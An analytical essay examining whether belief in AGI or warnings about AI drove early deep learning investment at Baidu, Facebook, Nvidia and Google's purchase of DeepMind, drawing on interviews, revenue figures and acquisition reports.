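In February 2015, Ng told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown and distracted from the jobs that automation would take. He said that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he responded to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, saying that he saw no "realistic path" from current work to what they feared.

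Ng famously said that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him saying this at a conference on 9 March 2016, but a blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023), dates the comparison to 2015. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* reproduces a longer version, in which he said the Martian problem might become serious "hundreds of years from now".

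Someone who dismisses the danger of AGI may still believe it is near, but Ng thought human-level machines were a very long way off and still ran one of the world's largest deep learning programmes. His remarks can't show why Baidu started investing, since he made them more than two years after its offer to Hinton. The timing also counts against warnings about AI as an explanation. InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) counted three such warnings from leading technologists since the previous October, but Baidu had already opened Ng's lab by that October.

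### The "China Brain"

Li's ambitions were larger than his earnings calls suggest. In March 2015 he proposed a national AI project, the "China Brain", to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology* (Meng, 2015) quotes him as saying that AI would "significantly improve and expand the capability of humankind". Li compared the project to the Apollo programme and invited the army to help pay for it (Perez, *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans*).

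The name suggests AGI more than the research areas Perez lists: human-machine interaction, data analysis, automated driving, medical diagnosis, drones and robots. Li justified the comparison with Apollo on industrial grounds, arguing in a China.org.cn report that a Chinese blog reposted that Apollo's steady demand for chips lowered their price and prepared the way for later industries. He was also asking the state to pay, so the proposal is weak evidence of what he would fund from Baidu's profits. Four years later he told China Daily (2019) that AI had not surpassed and dominated humans and never would. He may have meant to reassure the public, but a chief executive spending heavily to reach AGI would have had little reason to rule out success.

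### How good a test is Baidu?

Baidu invested early, and in public its leaders either ignored the warnings or ridiculed them. Its case is strong evidence that a search company could invest in deep learning without taking them seriously. It is weaker evidence that a company could do so without believing in AGI, because of Yu's dream and because Baidu was less isolated than its location suggests. Yu had worked in California for six years, Ng had come from Stanford and Google, and Li had been an engineer at an American search engine.

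Baidu was also watching Google. MIT Technology Review describes Baidu's reputation for copying American products, for example with a head-mounted computer that looked like Google Glass. In 2014 Ren Wu, a scientist at the institute, said that Baidu wanted at least 100 times the performance of Google Brain. The wish to outdo rivals led to a scandal in 2015, when the organisers of the ImageNet contest barred Baidu because its team had checked its answers against the hidden ones more often than the rules allowed. According to The Conversation, the team was trying to show what its expensive new supercomputer could do.

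Google's example probably affected how much and how quickly Baidu invested in deep learning. Google Brain had started a year before Yu's programme, so Baidu's investment could have depended indirectly on belief in AGI at Google. But Baidu would probably have invested even without that example, because it hired Yu, had its own speech and advertising results, and made Hinton an offer before Google did.

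The comparison is useful only for the early years. In *Import AI* Issue 52, Clark argues that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, helped provoke China's 2017 national AI strategy, which called for much more investment from both companies and the state. From then on, Chinese spending was partly a response to DeepMind, a laboratory that aimed at AGI, whatever Baidu's own leaders believed.

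## Why did Facebook set up an AI research lab?

Facebook began hiring well-known deep learning researchers about a year after Google and Baidu. Like them, it earned its money from advertising, but it had no web search engine to improve. Its main problem was choosing which posts and advertisements to show each person. It first tried machine learning on the News Feed, its central page of posts, in 2006. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, explained in *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever* (Higginbotham, 2016) that Facebook couldn't hire enough editors to choose what each person saw.

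In December 2013 Facebook announced a laboratory for basic research, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). FAIR published almost all its work, and its director wanted to build machines as intelligent as people. Better ranking was an obvious reason for Facebook to invest in deep learning, but a lab like this is harder to explain by advertising revenue.

### How Zuckerberg recruited LeCun

In 2013, when Facebook was nearly ten years old, Mark Zuckerberg, Schroepfer and other leaders considered what it would need to thrive for another 10 or 20 years. According to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, some Facebook engineers were already experimenting with convolutional networks, the type of neural network behind AlexNet. Zuckerberg saw promise in AI and hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain. He then approached Yann LeCun, the New York University professor who had invented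 convolutional networks. LeCun's work had already succeeded commercially. Fortune (2025) reports that bank machines using his system for reading handwritten digits at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States.

LeCun remembered Zuckerberg offering him "carte blanche" to build the best AI research lab in the world. He firmly believed that the best researchers would come only to a lab with ambitious long-term goals, and that it had to give them some freedom and be very open about its results. He also kept his professorship part-time. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reproduces his announcement of 9 December 2013, which gave the lab the goal of "bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" and ended by saying that Facebook was hiring.

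Zuckerberg did some of the hiring himself. He went to the research conference at Lake Tahoe where Hinton had auctioned his company a year earlier, and held a small reception for leading researchers the night before the announcement. The Conversation interpreted the lab as his response to Google, which had recently used deep learning to let people search their photographs for things like bicycles and sunsets. Facebook chose the lab's sites to suit recruits, and the New York office was a couple of blocks from LeCun's old office. Facebook planned a London office, but opened one in Paris instead after studying where it could find researchers. LeCun later said in TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) that London, DeepMind's home city, was "a more difficult turf to enter".

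If Facebook was responding to Google's photo search, it was afraid of a better product, which doesn't depend on anyone believing in AGI. But Facebook had also tried to buy DeepMind, whose founders aimed to build AGI, so some of the competition may have depended indirectly on their belief in AGI.

### DeepFace

The lab's first well-known result had an obvious use. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The program finds the eyes, nose and mouth, fits a three-dimensional model to the face, and uses the model to turn the face towards the viewer. A network with nine layers and more than 120 million weights then converts the face into a list of numbers, which should be similar for two photographs of the same person.

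DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photographs, mostly of celebrities. People were right 97.53% of the time. The best earlier program had scored 96.33%, so DeepFace cut the error rate by more than a quarter, from 3.67% to 2.65%.

Facebook had an unusual advantage in this work because its users uploaded photographs of their friends every day, while few universities could collect millions of labelled faces. Taigman and colleagues trained the network on 4.4 million labelled Facebook photographs of 4,030 people. When they used only a tenth of the photographs, the error rate on a separate set of Facebook photographs rose from 8.7% to 20.7%. They concluded that even more photographs would have helped.

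By 2015 DeepFace was the main technology behind Facebook's automatic photo tagging. Tagging may have kept people on the site longer, which would have let Facebook show them more advertisements, but Taigman and colleagues measured DeepFace's accuracy, not its effect on revenue. Higginbotham reports that privacy regulations kept Facebook from launching the face recognition feature of its photo-sharing app, Moments, in Europe.

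### The applied machine learning group

In September 2015 Facebook formed a separate Applied Machine Learning group, led by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. By April 2016 it had about 100 staff, and FAIR had about 50 researchers. Candela described the group as FAIR's commercialisation arm. At Microsoft, where he had worked before, he felt that new algorithms tended to stay with the teams that invented them. So his group ran a shared system, FBLearner Flow, on which any product team could train models. By March 2016, about 750 engineers in 40 product teams were using it.

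Moving a research model into a product took work, because researchers and product engineers wanted different things from their software. In *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook*, Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues (2018) explain that researchers used PyTorch, which made experiments easy to change, and could put up with a network that ran 30% slower. Engineers serving two billion people could not, so they used a faster system called Caffe2. They used to rewrite the training software for each model they took from the researchers. In late 2017 Facebook and its partners introduced ONNX, a common format for trained networks, to make it easier to move models between the two systems. Facebook would have had little reason to help build it if it had wanted FAIR only for show.

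The advertising model had the most direct effect on revenue. It chose between one and five advertisements to show in the News Feed from tens of thousands. A simple model discarded most of them, and more complex models ranked the rest. As at Baidu, predicting more accurately who would click brought in more income from the same space. Hazelwood and colleagues found that a day-old advertising model did measurably worse than an hour-old one, so Facebook had to keep paying for training even after it had built a good model.

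Translation saved money and probably kept people reading. More than half of Facebook's users didn't speak English, but most of the content was in it. By 2016 Facebook had replaced Microsoft's Bing Translate with its own models, which translated two billion News Feed items a day. The company also claimed that automatic video captions raised viewing time by 40%.

Content moderation was mainly a problem of volume. In *Facebook as an AI company*, Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president of AI, told Turck that 30,000 moderators could not check the billions of items people posted each day. Facebook used large language models, trained on a hundred languages at once, to help find hate speech and bullying. Even a company with no interest in AGI would have needed this advanced research.

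### LeCun's belief in human-level AI

The 2013 announcement promised "major advances" without mentioning human-level AI, but LeCun soon described a more ambitious aim. In 2015 he told Popular Science that he wanted a system he would call "unambiguously intelligent". Facebook's post for FAIR's fifth anniversary, quoted on the blog pbokelly (2018), described an effort to understand intelligence "so that we might create intelligent machines". In a 2024 interview, excerpted by OODA Loop, LeCun said that FAIR's mission was human-level intelligence. By then Facebook, renamed Meta, had made general intelligence a company goal, and in 2025 it reorganised its AI work around superintelligence. The earlier statements are therefore better evidence of what the lab was for.

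LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised rather than general, but this is mostly a disagreement about the word. He told Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, though he did not claim to know when. In 2020 he compared the obstacles to a series of brick walls and said that breaking through the first might take one year or twenty. Nobody knew how many more walls stood between the first and the intelligence of a rat, let alone a person.

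LeCun probably believed in AGI in the relevant sense, since he thought human-level AI was achievable and worth working on immediately, even if it was decades away. But Zuckerberg controlled the money, and by LeCun's account he asked for the best AI lab in the world, which is not the same as asking for human-level AI. LeCun also thought ambitious goals attracted researchers, so his stated aim could have helped Facebook recruit whether or not Zuckerberg believed in it.

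There is little evidence for the warnings claim at Facebook. Zuckerberg called doomsday predictions about AI irresponsible in 2017, and LeCun argued in 2019 that machines would have no drive to dominate people, because they had not evolved one. Pesenti, who had argued publicly with Elon Musk about AGI, told Turck that talk of computers taking over the world distracted people from present problems such as bias. These remarks came years after FAIR opened and can't show what Facebook's leaders thought in 2013. But the lab opened about ten months before leading technologists began a run of warnings in October 2014, so those warnings can't have prompted it. Ng dismissed the danger partly because he thought human-level machines were very far off, but LeCun was working to build them when he dismissed it, so his belief in AGI did not come from fear of it.

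### Why publish the research?

LeCun gave TNW a commercial reason for publishing FAIR's research, though a company that expects research to bring in revenue would normally keep the results from its competitors. Facebook made money from a new method by using it in its own services, which a competitor that copied the method would still lack. He thought a lead over Google in any one technology never lasted more than a few months. When FAIR posted a paper on networks with a separate memory, DeepMind posted one on a very similar idea three days later. Facebook's larger problem was that the science it needed didn't exist yet, and other people would help develop it if they could build on FAIR's work.

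Facebook's choices about what to keep private support this explanation. It published research papers and software but kept FBLearner Flow internal, and it said the platform was useless without Facebook's data. Pesenti also pointed out that Facebook didn't sell AI. It therefore lost no customers by giving models away, and it could use any improvements that outsiders made.

This makes open publication compatible with the returns claim, but recruitment probably mattered more at the start. LeCun said that the best scientists would refuse to join a company that barred them from discussing their work. Deep learning experts were so scarce that Facebook could not easily hire others who would accept secrecy. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, compared their pay to that of first-year quarterbacks in American football, according to MIT Technology Review. Permission to publish was a benefit of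 the job for researchers who cared about their standing among other scientists, and Facebook gave up little by granting it.

Facebook's leaders may also have seen the lab as insurance. Suppose each of FAIR's 50 researchers in 2016 cost $2 million a year, including computers and support staff. The lab would then cost $100 million a year, or about 0.6% of Facebook's 2015 revenue of roughly $18 billion. That would be a fair price for removing a 1% chance each year of losing 60% of revenue to a rival with better AI. These numbers are illustrative, but a chief executive who made this kind of estimate could approve the lab while doubting that AGI was near. The estimate is also consistent with leaders planning 10 or 20 years ahead.

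Prestige is harder to test as a motive. Zuckerberg wanted the best lab in the world, which sounds like a wish for prestige, but he could also have wanted it for commercial reasons, because a prestigious lab attracts engineers. Schroepfer claimed that FAIR and the applied group had both paid for themselves by 2016, but he didn't explain how he had calculated this, and he was defending his own department.

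### Research or ranking?

Facebook didn't publish separate budgets for FAIR and for its ranking and advertising models, but judging by its staff and computers, it probably spent more on the ranking and advertising models. FAIR had about 50 researchers when 750 engineers were using the applied group's platform. Those engineers also had other work, so the budgets did not necessarily differ by a factor of 15. In 2020 Pesenti said that Facebook had more machine learning engineers in its product teams than in his whole AI organisation, which included FAIR.

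The difference in computing was probably even greater. Hazelwood and colleagues report that serving the News Feed took about ten times as much computing capacity as face recognition and a hundred times as much as translation. Computer vision, where FAIR first became known, needed only a small fraction of Facebook's machine learning resources. Pesenti said inference was still the company's largest machine learning cost in 2020, because each new post triggered hundreds of models. Research training runs were becoming more expensive, but he thought their costs could not keep growing tenfold each year.

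Ranking and advertising therefore almost certainly received most of the money, and probably still did at the end of 2022. Facebook would have paid for that work without LeCun or anyone else who wanted human-level AI. FAIR depended more on people like that. Without them, Facebook would probably still have hired deep learning researchers, but it might have put them in product teams and given them less freedom to work on problems with no clear product use.

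## What took Nvidia from graphics chips to deep learning?

Google, Baidu and Facebook trained neural networks on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had no search engine or news feed of its own to improve, so it could profit from deep learning only if other companies wanted it enough to buy hardware for it. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games and was still running it in 2016, announced in April of that year that the company had gone "all-on in deep learning". He may have believed that AGI was coming, or only that neural networks would become a common kind of software and would run best on his chips.

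### Why a graphics chip suits a neural network

A game has to work out the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. It does nearly the same calculation for each pixel and doesn't have to finish one before starting the next. A graphics processing unit (GPU) therefore has hundreds or thousands of simple cores that work at the same time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few fast cores, which suit programs where each step depends on the one before.

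Neural networks, like computer graphics, require many calculations that can be done at the same time. Suppose a layer takes in 4,000 numbers and produces 4,000, with a weight for every pair. It needs 16 million multiplications for each training example, and none depends on the result of another. Engineers usually train on many examples at once, so a batch of 128 photographs requires about two billion multiplications in that one layer. The layers have to run in order, but a single layer provides enough work for every core on a graphics chip.

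### CUDA and the slowing PC market

Early GPUs could do this arithmetic, but they were awkward to use for anything except graphics. According to BTW Media, scientists had to format their data as image textures and express their calculations as drawing operations. Ian Buck, then at Stanford, worked on Brook, a system that let programmers use an extended version of the C language instead. Nvidia hired him in 2004, unveiled CUDA, its own system for general computing on GPUs, in 2006, and released the software the following year.

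With CUDA, a programmer writes a function called a kernel, and the GPU runs many copies of it at once on different pieces of data. The programmer groups the copies into blocks that can run independently. A cheap GPU runs a few blocks at a time and an expensive one runs many, so the same program works on both. The CPU runs the rest of the program and passes the heavy arithmetic to the GPU.

Nvidia designed CUDA for scientific computing. Early users simulated molecules, reconstructed medical scans and modelled the flow of fluids, and CUDA's designers reported in 2008 that it made some molecular simulations 10 to 100 times faster. Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States built and ran until 2019, had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, while AlexNet used two gaming cards.

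The business reason was that Nvidia's main market was slowing down. In Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia* (2023), a podcast about the company's history, the investor and board member Mark Stevens recalled that growth in PCs was levelling off. He thought Nvidia would always be "knocking heads with Intel" unless it found a market that nobody else was in. Stevens was speaking long afterwards, and Nvidia's *2017 Annual Review* (2017) shows that he was off the board between 2006 and 2008, when CUDA came out. But his account is plausible, because people who want to look far-sighted don't usually invent a worry about their core business, and a company with that worry might build a tool for chemists and physicists.

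CUDA's cost to Nvidia is hard to estimate. Nvidia put CUDA on its gaming cards, so it paid for circuits and software that most gamers never used, years before sales to scientists could cover the expense. It doesn't report CUDA's revenue separately. Its profit margin and share price both fell steeply in 2008, but the financial crisis and a batch of defective laptop chips also hurt the company that year, so neither fall measures the cost of CUDA.

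### How a prototype became cuDNN

Andrew Ng, who later helped start Google Brain and ran Baidu's laboratories, began using GPUs for neural networks at Stanford around 2008. His student Ian Goodfellow helped him build the first server in a dormitory room. Ng told Sequoia Capital that networks trained 10 or even 100 times faster on it.

Nvidia's link to this work was Bryan Catanzaro, who joined its research department in 2011. In the deeplearning.ai interview *Working AI*, he traced his interest in machine learning to a 2001 internship at Intel, where he worked on circuits for processors that were supposed to run at 10 GHz but never did. He concluded that chips that do one thing after another were reaching their limit, so he looked for problems that a computer could split into many parts, and machine learning was one. He still thought neural networks were old-fashioned and unlikely to solve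 anything important.

Catanzaro and Ng's group set out to match a Google Brain experiment in which a network learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos. Huang said in *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, the text of an early 2016 talk, that Google had used 2,000 CPUs and the Stanford team needed 12 GPUs. Catanzaro compared three GPU servers with 1,000 ordinary ones, which is consistent with Huang's figures if each GPU server held four chips and each ordinary server two. Catanzaro gave part of the credit to efficient software. A university could afford three servers, so research that had required one of Google's data centres was now possible almost anywhere.

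Catanzaro had also been writing a small library of ready-made code for running neural networks on GPUs. Air Mail reports that when he showed the prototype to Nvidia's software team in early 2013, they panned it. Huang was more enthusiastic. Ng recalled that Huang committed to deep learning early and gave it more resources "pretty quickly". Nvidia turned the prototype into a product called cuDNN, and InfoQ's *Nvidia Introduces cuDNN, a CUDA-based library for Deep Neural Networks* (2014) dates its release to September 2014.

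Nvidia's cuDNN library saved researchers a tedious job. Each group had been writing its own GPU code for the few operations that take up most of the training time, and had to retune it for each new chip. Nvidia did this work once for everyone and released the library for free.

Nvidia published two measurements of the speed-up. *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library*, the post that launched the library, says that a GPU running cuDNN trained a standard image network more than 10 times as fast as a CPU. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) reports that adding the library to Caffe, a popular program for building networks, made it 36% faster. Caffe could already use GPUs. If the two tests are roughly comparable, a GPU without cuDNN was already more than seven times as fast as a CPU (10 / 1.36 ≈ 7.4), and most of the gain came from the chip and from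 CUDA, which Nvidia had built for other customers.

By the time Chetlur and colleagues published their paper, Catanzaro had moved to Baidu, one of Nvidia's customers. He returned to Nvidia in 2016 to start a deep learning laboratory and was at first its only member.

### How large was the bet?

Nvidia's own accounts date the decision earlier than this story suggests. Burt (2016), in *Nvidia Makes Good on Push Into AI, Deep Learning*, reports from Huang's April 2016 keynote that executives had decided five years earlier to put a lot of resources into AI. That would be 2011, yet in 2013 the company's software team turned down the library that became its main deep learning product. More likely, a few researchers took an interest in 2011, and Huang made deep learning a company-wide priority between that rejection and the library's launch in 2014.

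In 2023 Huang described the change as a "giant pivot" that added costs and drew attention away from games, but Nvidia's accounts make it look less risky. *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* reports that in the year to January 2017, revenue rose by 38% and operating expenses, excluding stock-based pay and one-off items, rose by 8%. Gaming still brought in $4.06 billion of the $6.91 billion in revenue. From fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2017, Nvidia paid shareholders $4.02 billion in dividends and share repurchases, or 88% of its free cash flow. Free cash flow is what remains after research spending, so these payments show that Nvidia had billions of dollars left over during the pivot, not that it spent little on research.

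Huang therefore didn't need to be very confident about AI. He was adding a business to a profitable games company, using chips it already designed and software it had already paid for. A modest chance of a large new market would have justified doing so.

### Who bought the chips?

The first buyers of Nvidia's GPUs for deep learning were researchers. In its 2014 launch post, Nvidia named Adobe, Baidu, Nuance and Yandex as companies that had publicly acknowledged using GPUs for deep learning. In early 2016 Huang said Baidu, Google, Facebook and Microsoft had been the first to adopt them, for speech, translation, photo tagging and recommendations. He also said Nvidia was working on deep learning with more than 3,400 companies, nearly 35 times as many as two years earlier, which implies about 100 at that time.

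Nvidia's sales to data centres are a rough measure of this demand, because they also include sales for traditional supercomputing and data analysis, according to TOP500's *NVIDIA Reports Strong First Quarter on Record Datacenter Revenue* (2017). Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2017 is mostly calendar 2016.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Buyers and uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2016 | $339 million | Supercomputing centres, and internet companies starting to use deep learning |
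| Fiscal 2017 | $830 million | Deep learning training, cloud and virtual computing, first DGX-1 sales |
| Fiscal 2018 | $1.9 billion | Companies running machine learning in their data centres |
| August to October 2025 | $51.2 billion | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| May to July 2026 | $89.0 billion | The same groups |
| August to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | Operators of the largest data centres ($60.1 billion); AI cloud providers, industry and other businesses |

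The fiscal 2018 figure comes from Fortune (2018), and the later ones from Nvidia's quarterly reports for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and the second and third quarters of fiscal 2027. Data-centre revenue had been about $317 million in fiscal 2015, so it hardly grew in the year after cuDNN appeared. It was about $3 billion in both fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2020, then reached about $15 billion in fiscal 2023 and $115 billion in fiscal 2025. At the latest rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue matches its total for fiscal 2018 in less than two days.

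Labs whose stated purpose was to build AGI could not have accounted for much of the early demand. In April 2016 Nvidia introduced the DGX-1, a $129,000 computer with eight of its newest GPUs, which Huang said matched 250 ordinary servers. Burt reports that the first machines were to go to universities, including Stanford and Toronto, while Huang expected cloud companies such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft to be the first to use the new chip itself. That August, Huang personally delivered a DGX-1 to OpenAI, a San Francisco lab founded eight months earlier to build AGI. At its list price, that machine was worth about 0.016% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year, though people now often describe its delivery as the start of the AI boom.

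One rough way to date the change is to count 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue as a visible share. To reach that, AGI-oriented labs would have had to buy about $17 million of hardware in fiscal 2016, $42 million in fiscal 2017 and $95 million in fiscal 2018, directly or through cloud rentals. OpenAI was a small non-profit in those years, and DeepMind could use Google's computers, some of which ran on Google's own chip, the TPU.

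The first sum that could plausibly have mattered to Nvidia was the $1 billion that Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI in July 2019. If half of it paid for Nvidia hardware over three years, that would be about $167 million a year, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $3 billion. So the earliest likely date for an effect is late 2019 or 2020, or later if OpenAI spent the money slowly or used most of it for electricity, buildings and staff.

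In late 2025, GamesBeat reported that Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI spent $200 billion over five years, that would be $10 billion a quarter, about a fifth of what Nvidia's data-centre business was then earning. Nvidia's sales figures understate the role of labs like OpenAI, because when a lab rents computers from Microsoft, Nvidia's customer is Microsoft.

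### A computing market or AGI?

Belief in a new computing market and belief in AGI are both reasons to build better chips for neural networks. But an investment based on the first belief only needs neural networks to be useful in many products, and it can be very profitable even if no machine ever matches a human being.

Nvidia's publications from the time fit the market explanation much better. In its launch post for cuDNN, Nvidia mentioned the old goal of a computer that could do any work a person can do, and said that reaching it "still appears to be in the distant future". It then listed fraud detection, internet search, image tagging and cheque processing. A company trying to sell the idea of AGI would be unlikely to put that remark in the first paragraph of a product announcement.

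Huang's main argument in his 2016 talk was about hardware. He said deep learning needed a new kind of computer because it was a new way to write software, in which the computer learns from examples instead of following written rules. He also spoke in grander terms, calling AI the "final frontier" of computing and mentioning a network that had reached postgraduate level on an IQ test. He went on to describe driverless cars, factory robots and medical scans, and Nvidia was selling separate products for cars and robots. A chief executive who expected AGI within a few years would have had less reason to assign engineers to driver assistance.

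Nvidia made bolder claims about AI as its sales rose. In its annual filing for fiscal 2017, it said that the GPU "simulates human intelligence", and in his letter to shareholders that April, Huang predicted that AI would change "the very structure and fabric of society". Both statements came after data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, so they can't have caused the earlier success, though they could have led to later investment.

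Huang's later account isn't about AGI either. He told Sequoia Capital that several university laboratories had contacted Nvidia at about the same time, which made the company think it could create "a new type of computing model". He said Nvidia habitually invested in "zero billion dollar markets", meaning markets that didn't exist yet. This retelling makes the decision sound braver than other accounts suggest, but he gives the same motive as in 2016. That consistency is some evidence that belief in AGI didn't drive the decision, since after ChatGPT he could easily have claimed to have foreseen AGI. He may still have privately believed in AGI in 2013, and only internal papers from that year could settle whether he did.

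There is no sign that warnings about AI influenced Huang. By 2026 he was openly frustrated with "doomers" and their influence in Washington, as Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* notes.

Belief in AGI could also have reached Nvidia through its users, such as Ng, whose work with Catanzaro got the company's attention. But without Ng, Nvidia would still have heard from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and Yann LeCun's in New York. It would have made a larger difference if none of these researchers had wanted to build thinking machines, but most had held that ambition for decades before anyone at Nvidia paid attention to it.

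### What would have existed anyway?

If nobody at Nvidia or among its customers had ever talked about AGI, gamers would still have paid for faster graphics chips every year, and they were still Nvidia's largest group of customers in fiscal 2017. Scientists would still have had CUDA, which came out six years before AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky could have bought the same two cards and trained AlexNet in the same five or six days. Google, Baidu and Facebook would then have wanted more chips for speech recognition, advertising and photographs, and Nvidia would have had a commercial reason to serve them.

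The counterfactual is less certain for the years after 2013, when Nvidia began to design its products for deep learning. Huang, who was promoting Nvidia's chips, claimed in 2016 that training had become 50 times faster in three years. Moore's law, which Sequoia Capital describes as a tenfold improvement every five years, would have made training about four times faster in that time. If Huang's figure is right, work aimed at deep learning accounts for the remaining factor of about 12. Some of that gain came from better algorithms, which Nvidia developed with outside researchers.

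Nvidia would have had good reason to do most of that work for product companies alone, because they were the customers with money. Without any AGI narrative, chips might have been slightly slower by 2018, if fewer researchers had entered the field and asked for faster ones. The difference could be much larger for the chips of the 2020s, because by then Nvidia was designing for customers who wanted to train the largest possible models, and some of them were trying to build AGI.

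## Did Google buy DeepMind because it believed in AGI?

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the London company had about 50 employees and had not released a product. Demis Hassabis, who founded it in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that they wanted it to be the first company to build AGI. Google could estimate what a better speech recogniser was worth, but it is hard to see what revenue it could have forecast from DeepMind. Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind at about the same time, so the two bidders can be compared.

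### How Hassabis came to sell

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The auction of Geoffrey Hinton's company showed him how much large firms would pay for researchers. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that he decided he had no choice but to sell, and that by the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* disputes that he had to sell, saying that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had a plan to pay for research by making games. Hassabis told Fortune that he knew he was "sort of underselling", but that Google's computing power would bring AGI sooner.

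*Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (Gannes, 2014) reported when the news broke that Larry Page, Google's chief executive, led the deal himself. Page had seen a demonstration of a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Atari video games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, in this case the game's score. A neural network gradually learned to predict, from the screen image alone, which moves would raise the score.

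DeepMind published results for seven games in December 2013. Its program beat an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but according to MIT Technology Review, it did less well at games such as Space Invaders, where the best strategy is less obvious. Hodson writes that the program that had mastered Breakout would fail if somebody moved the player's bat even slightly higher up the screen.

A believer in AGI would have noticed that one method had learned several games without a programmer writing rules for any of them. But a manager with no interest in AGI could have wanted the method too, because Google ran many programs that chose what to show a user and got back only a crude signal, such as a click.

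Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), adds that Jeff Dean of Google Brain looked at DeepMind's code. Dean had a practical reason to look, since DeepMind was to report to him, according to City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. Reading code is a good way to judge engineers' competence, but it can't show whether they are on the way to AGI.

### $400 million or $650 million?

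Google did not announce a price, so the figures come from unnamed sources. Gannes reported $400 million. On the same day, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported more than $500 million. A day later, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of between $400 million and $500 million. Hodson later reported $600 million, and Metz and colleagues reported $650 million.

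Part of the disagreement may come from confusing pounds with dollars. City A.M. and The Conversation's *What does Google want with DeepMind* both gave the price as £400 million. Silicon UK's *UK AI firm DeepMind bought by Google* converted $400 million to £242 million, a rate of about $1.65 to the pound. At that rate, £400 million is about $660 million, very close to the figure that Metz and colleagues reported almost ten years later. The simplest explanation is that someone reported a price in pounds as dollars. The British outlets could instead have reported dollars as pounds, but then the match with the later figure would be a coincidence.

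The sources' figures may also differ because one included the founders' earn-outs and another did not. Hodson mentions these earn-outs, which were compensation from the sale that the founders could keep only after staying for some years. About $650 million is the more likely total.

### What were fifty people worth?

Yoshua Bengio estimated that DeepMind employed about a dozen deep learning experts, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and he thought this was the main reason Google bought it. Gannes's sources also said Google was largely buying talent. Mallaby describes a valuation per engineer and says the final price was about twice the negotiator's estimate.

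Hinton's auction gives a rough way to check how much of the price the staff could explain:

1. Google paid about $14.7 million for each member of Hinton's team.
2. At that rate, a dozen experts would cost about $176 million.
3. If the other 38 employees were worth $3 million each, which is a generous guess, they would add $114 million.
4. The total is $290 million.

Google paid more than twice that if the price was $650 million, but only about 40% more if it was $400 million. The argument that Google must have been buying something besides DeepMind's staff therefore depends on the higher price being correct, and even then the extra $360 million has ordinary explanations. Companies had spent another year competing for the same experts, buying a quarter of those experts at once kept them away from competitors, and Google was bidding against Facebook.

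Google could also afford to overpay for DeepMind, and it was buying companies so often that it didn't need a strong conviction about each one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* says Google had $56.5 billion to spare, so DeepMind cost about 1.2% of that. Google had recently agreed to pay $3.2 billion for Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, and the newspaper counted DeepMind as Google's ninth robotics-oriented acquisition in a little over a year.

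### Giving up control of AGI

The founders' two conditions were that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. According to Hodson's source, the companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. According to a review of Mallaby's biography posted on the forum LessWrong, Suleyman was the founder who pressed hardest for the board.

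Google accepted limits on its control of AGI, which is unusual for a buyer paying hundreds of millions of dollars. Its consent fits a sceptic about AGI at least as well as a believer, unless the believer cared more about AGI existing than about owning it. An executive who considered AGI a fantasy would see no loss in signing away control of it, and would get a dozen experts in return. The same promise might have been the biggest concession Google ever made if the executive expected AGI within 20 years.

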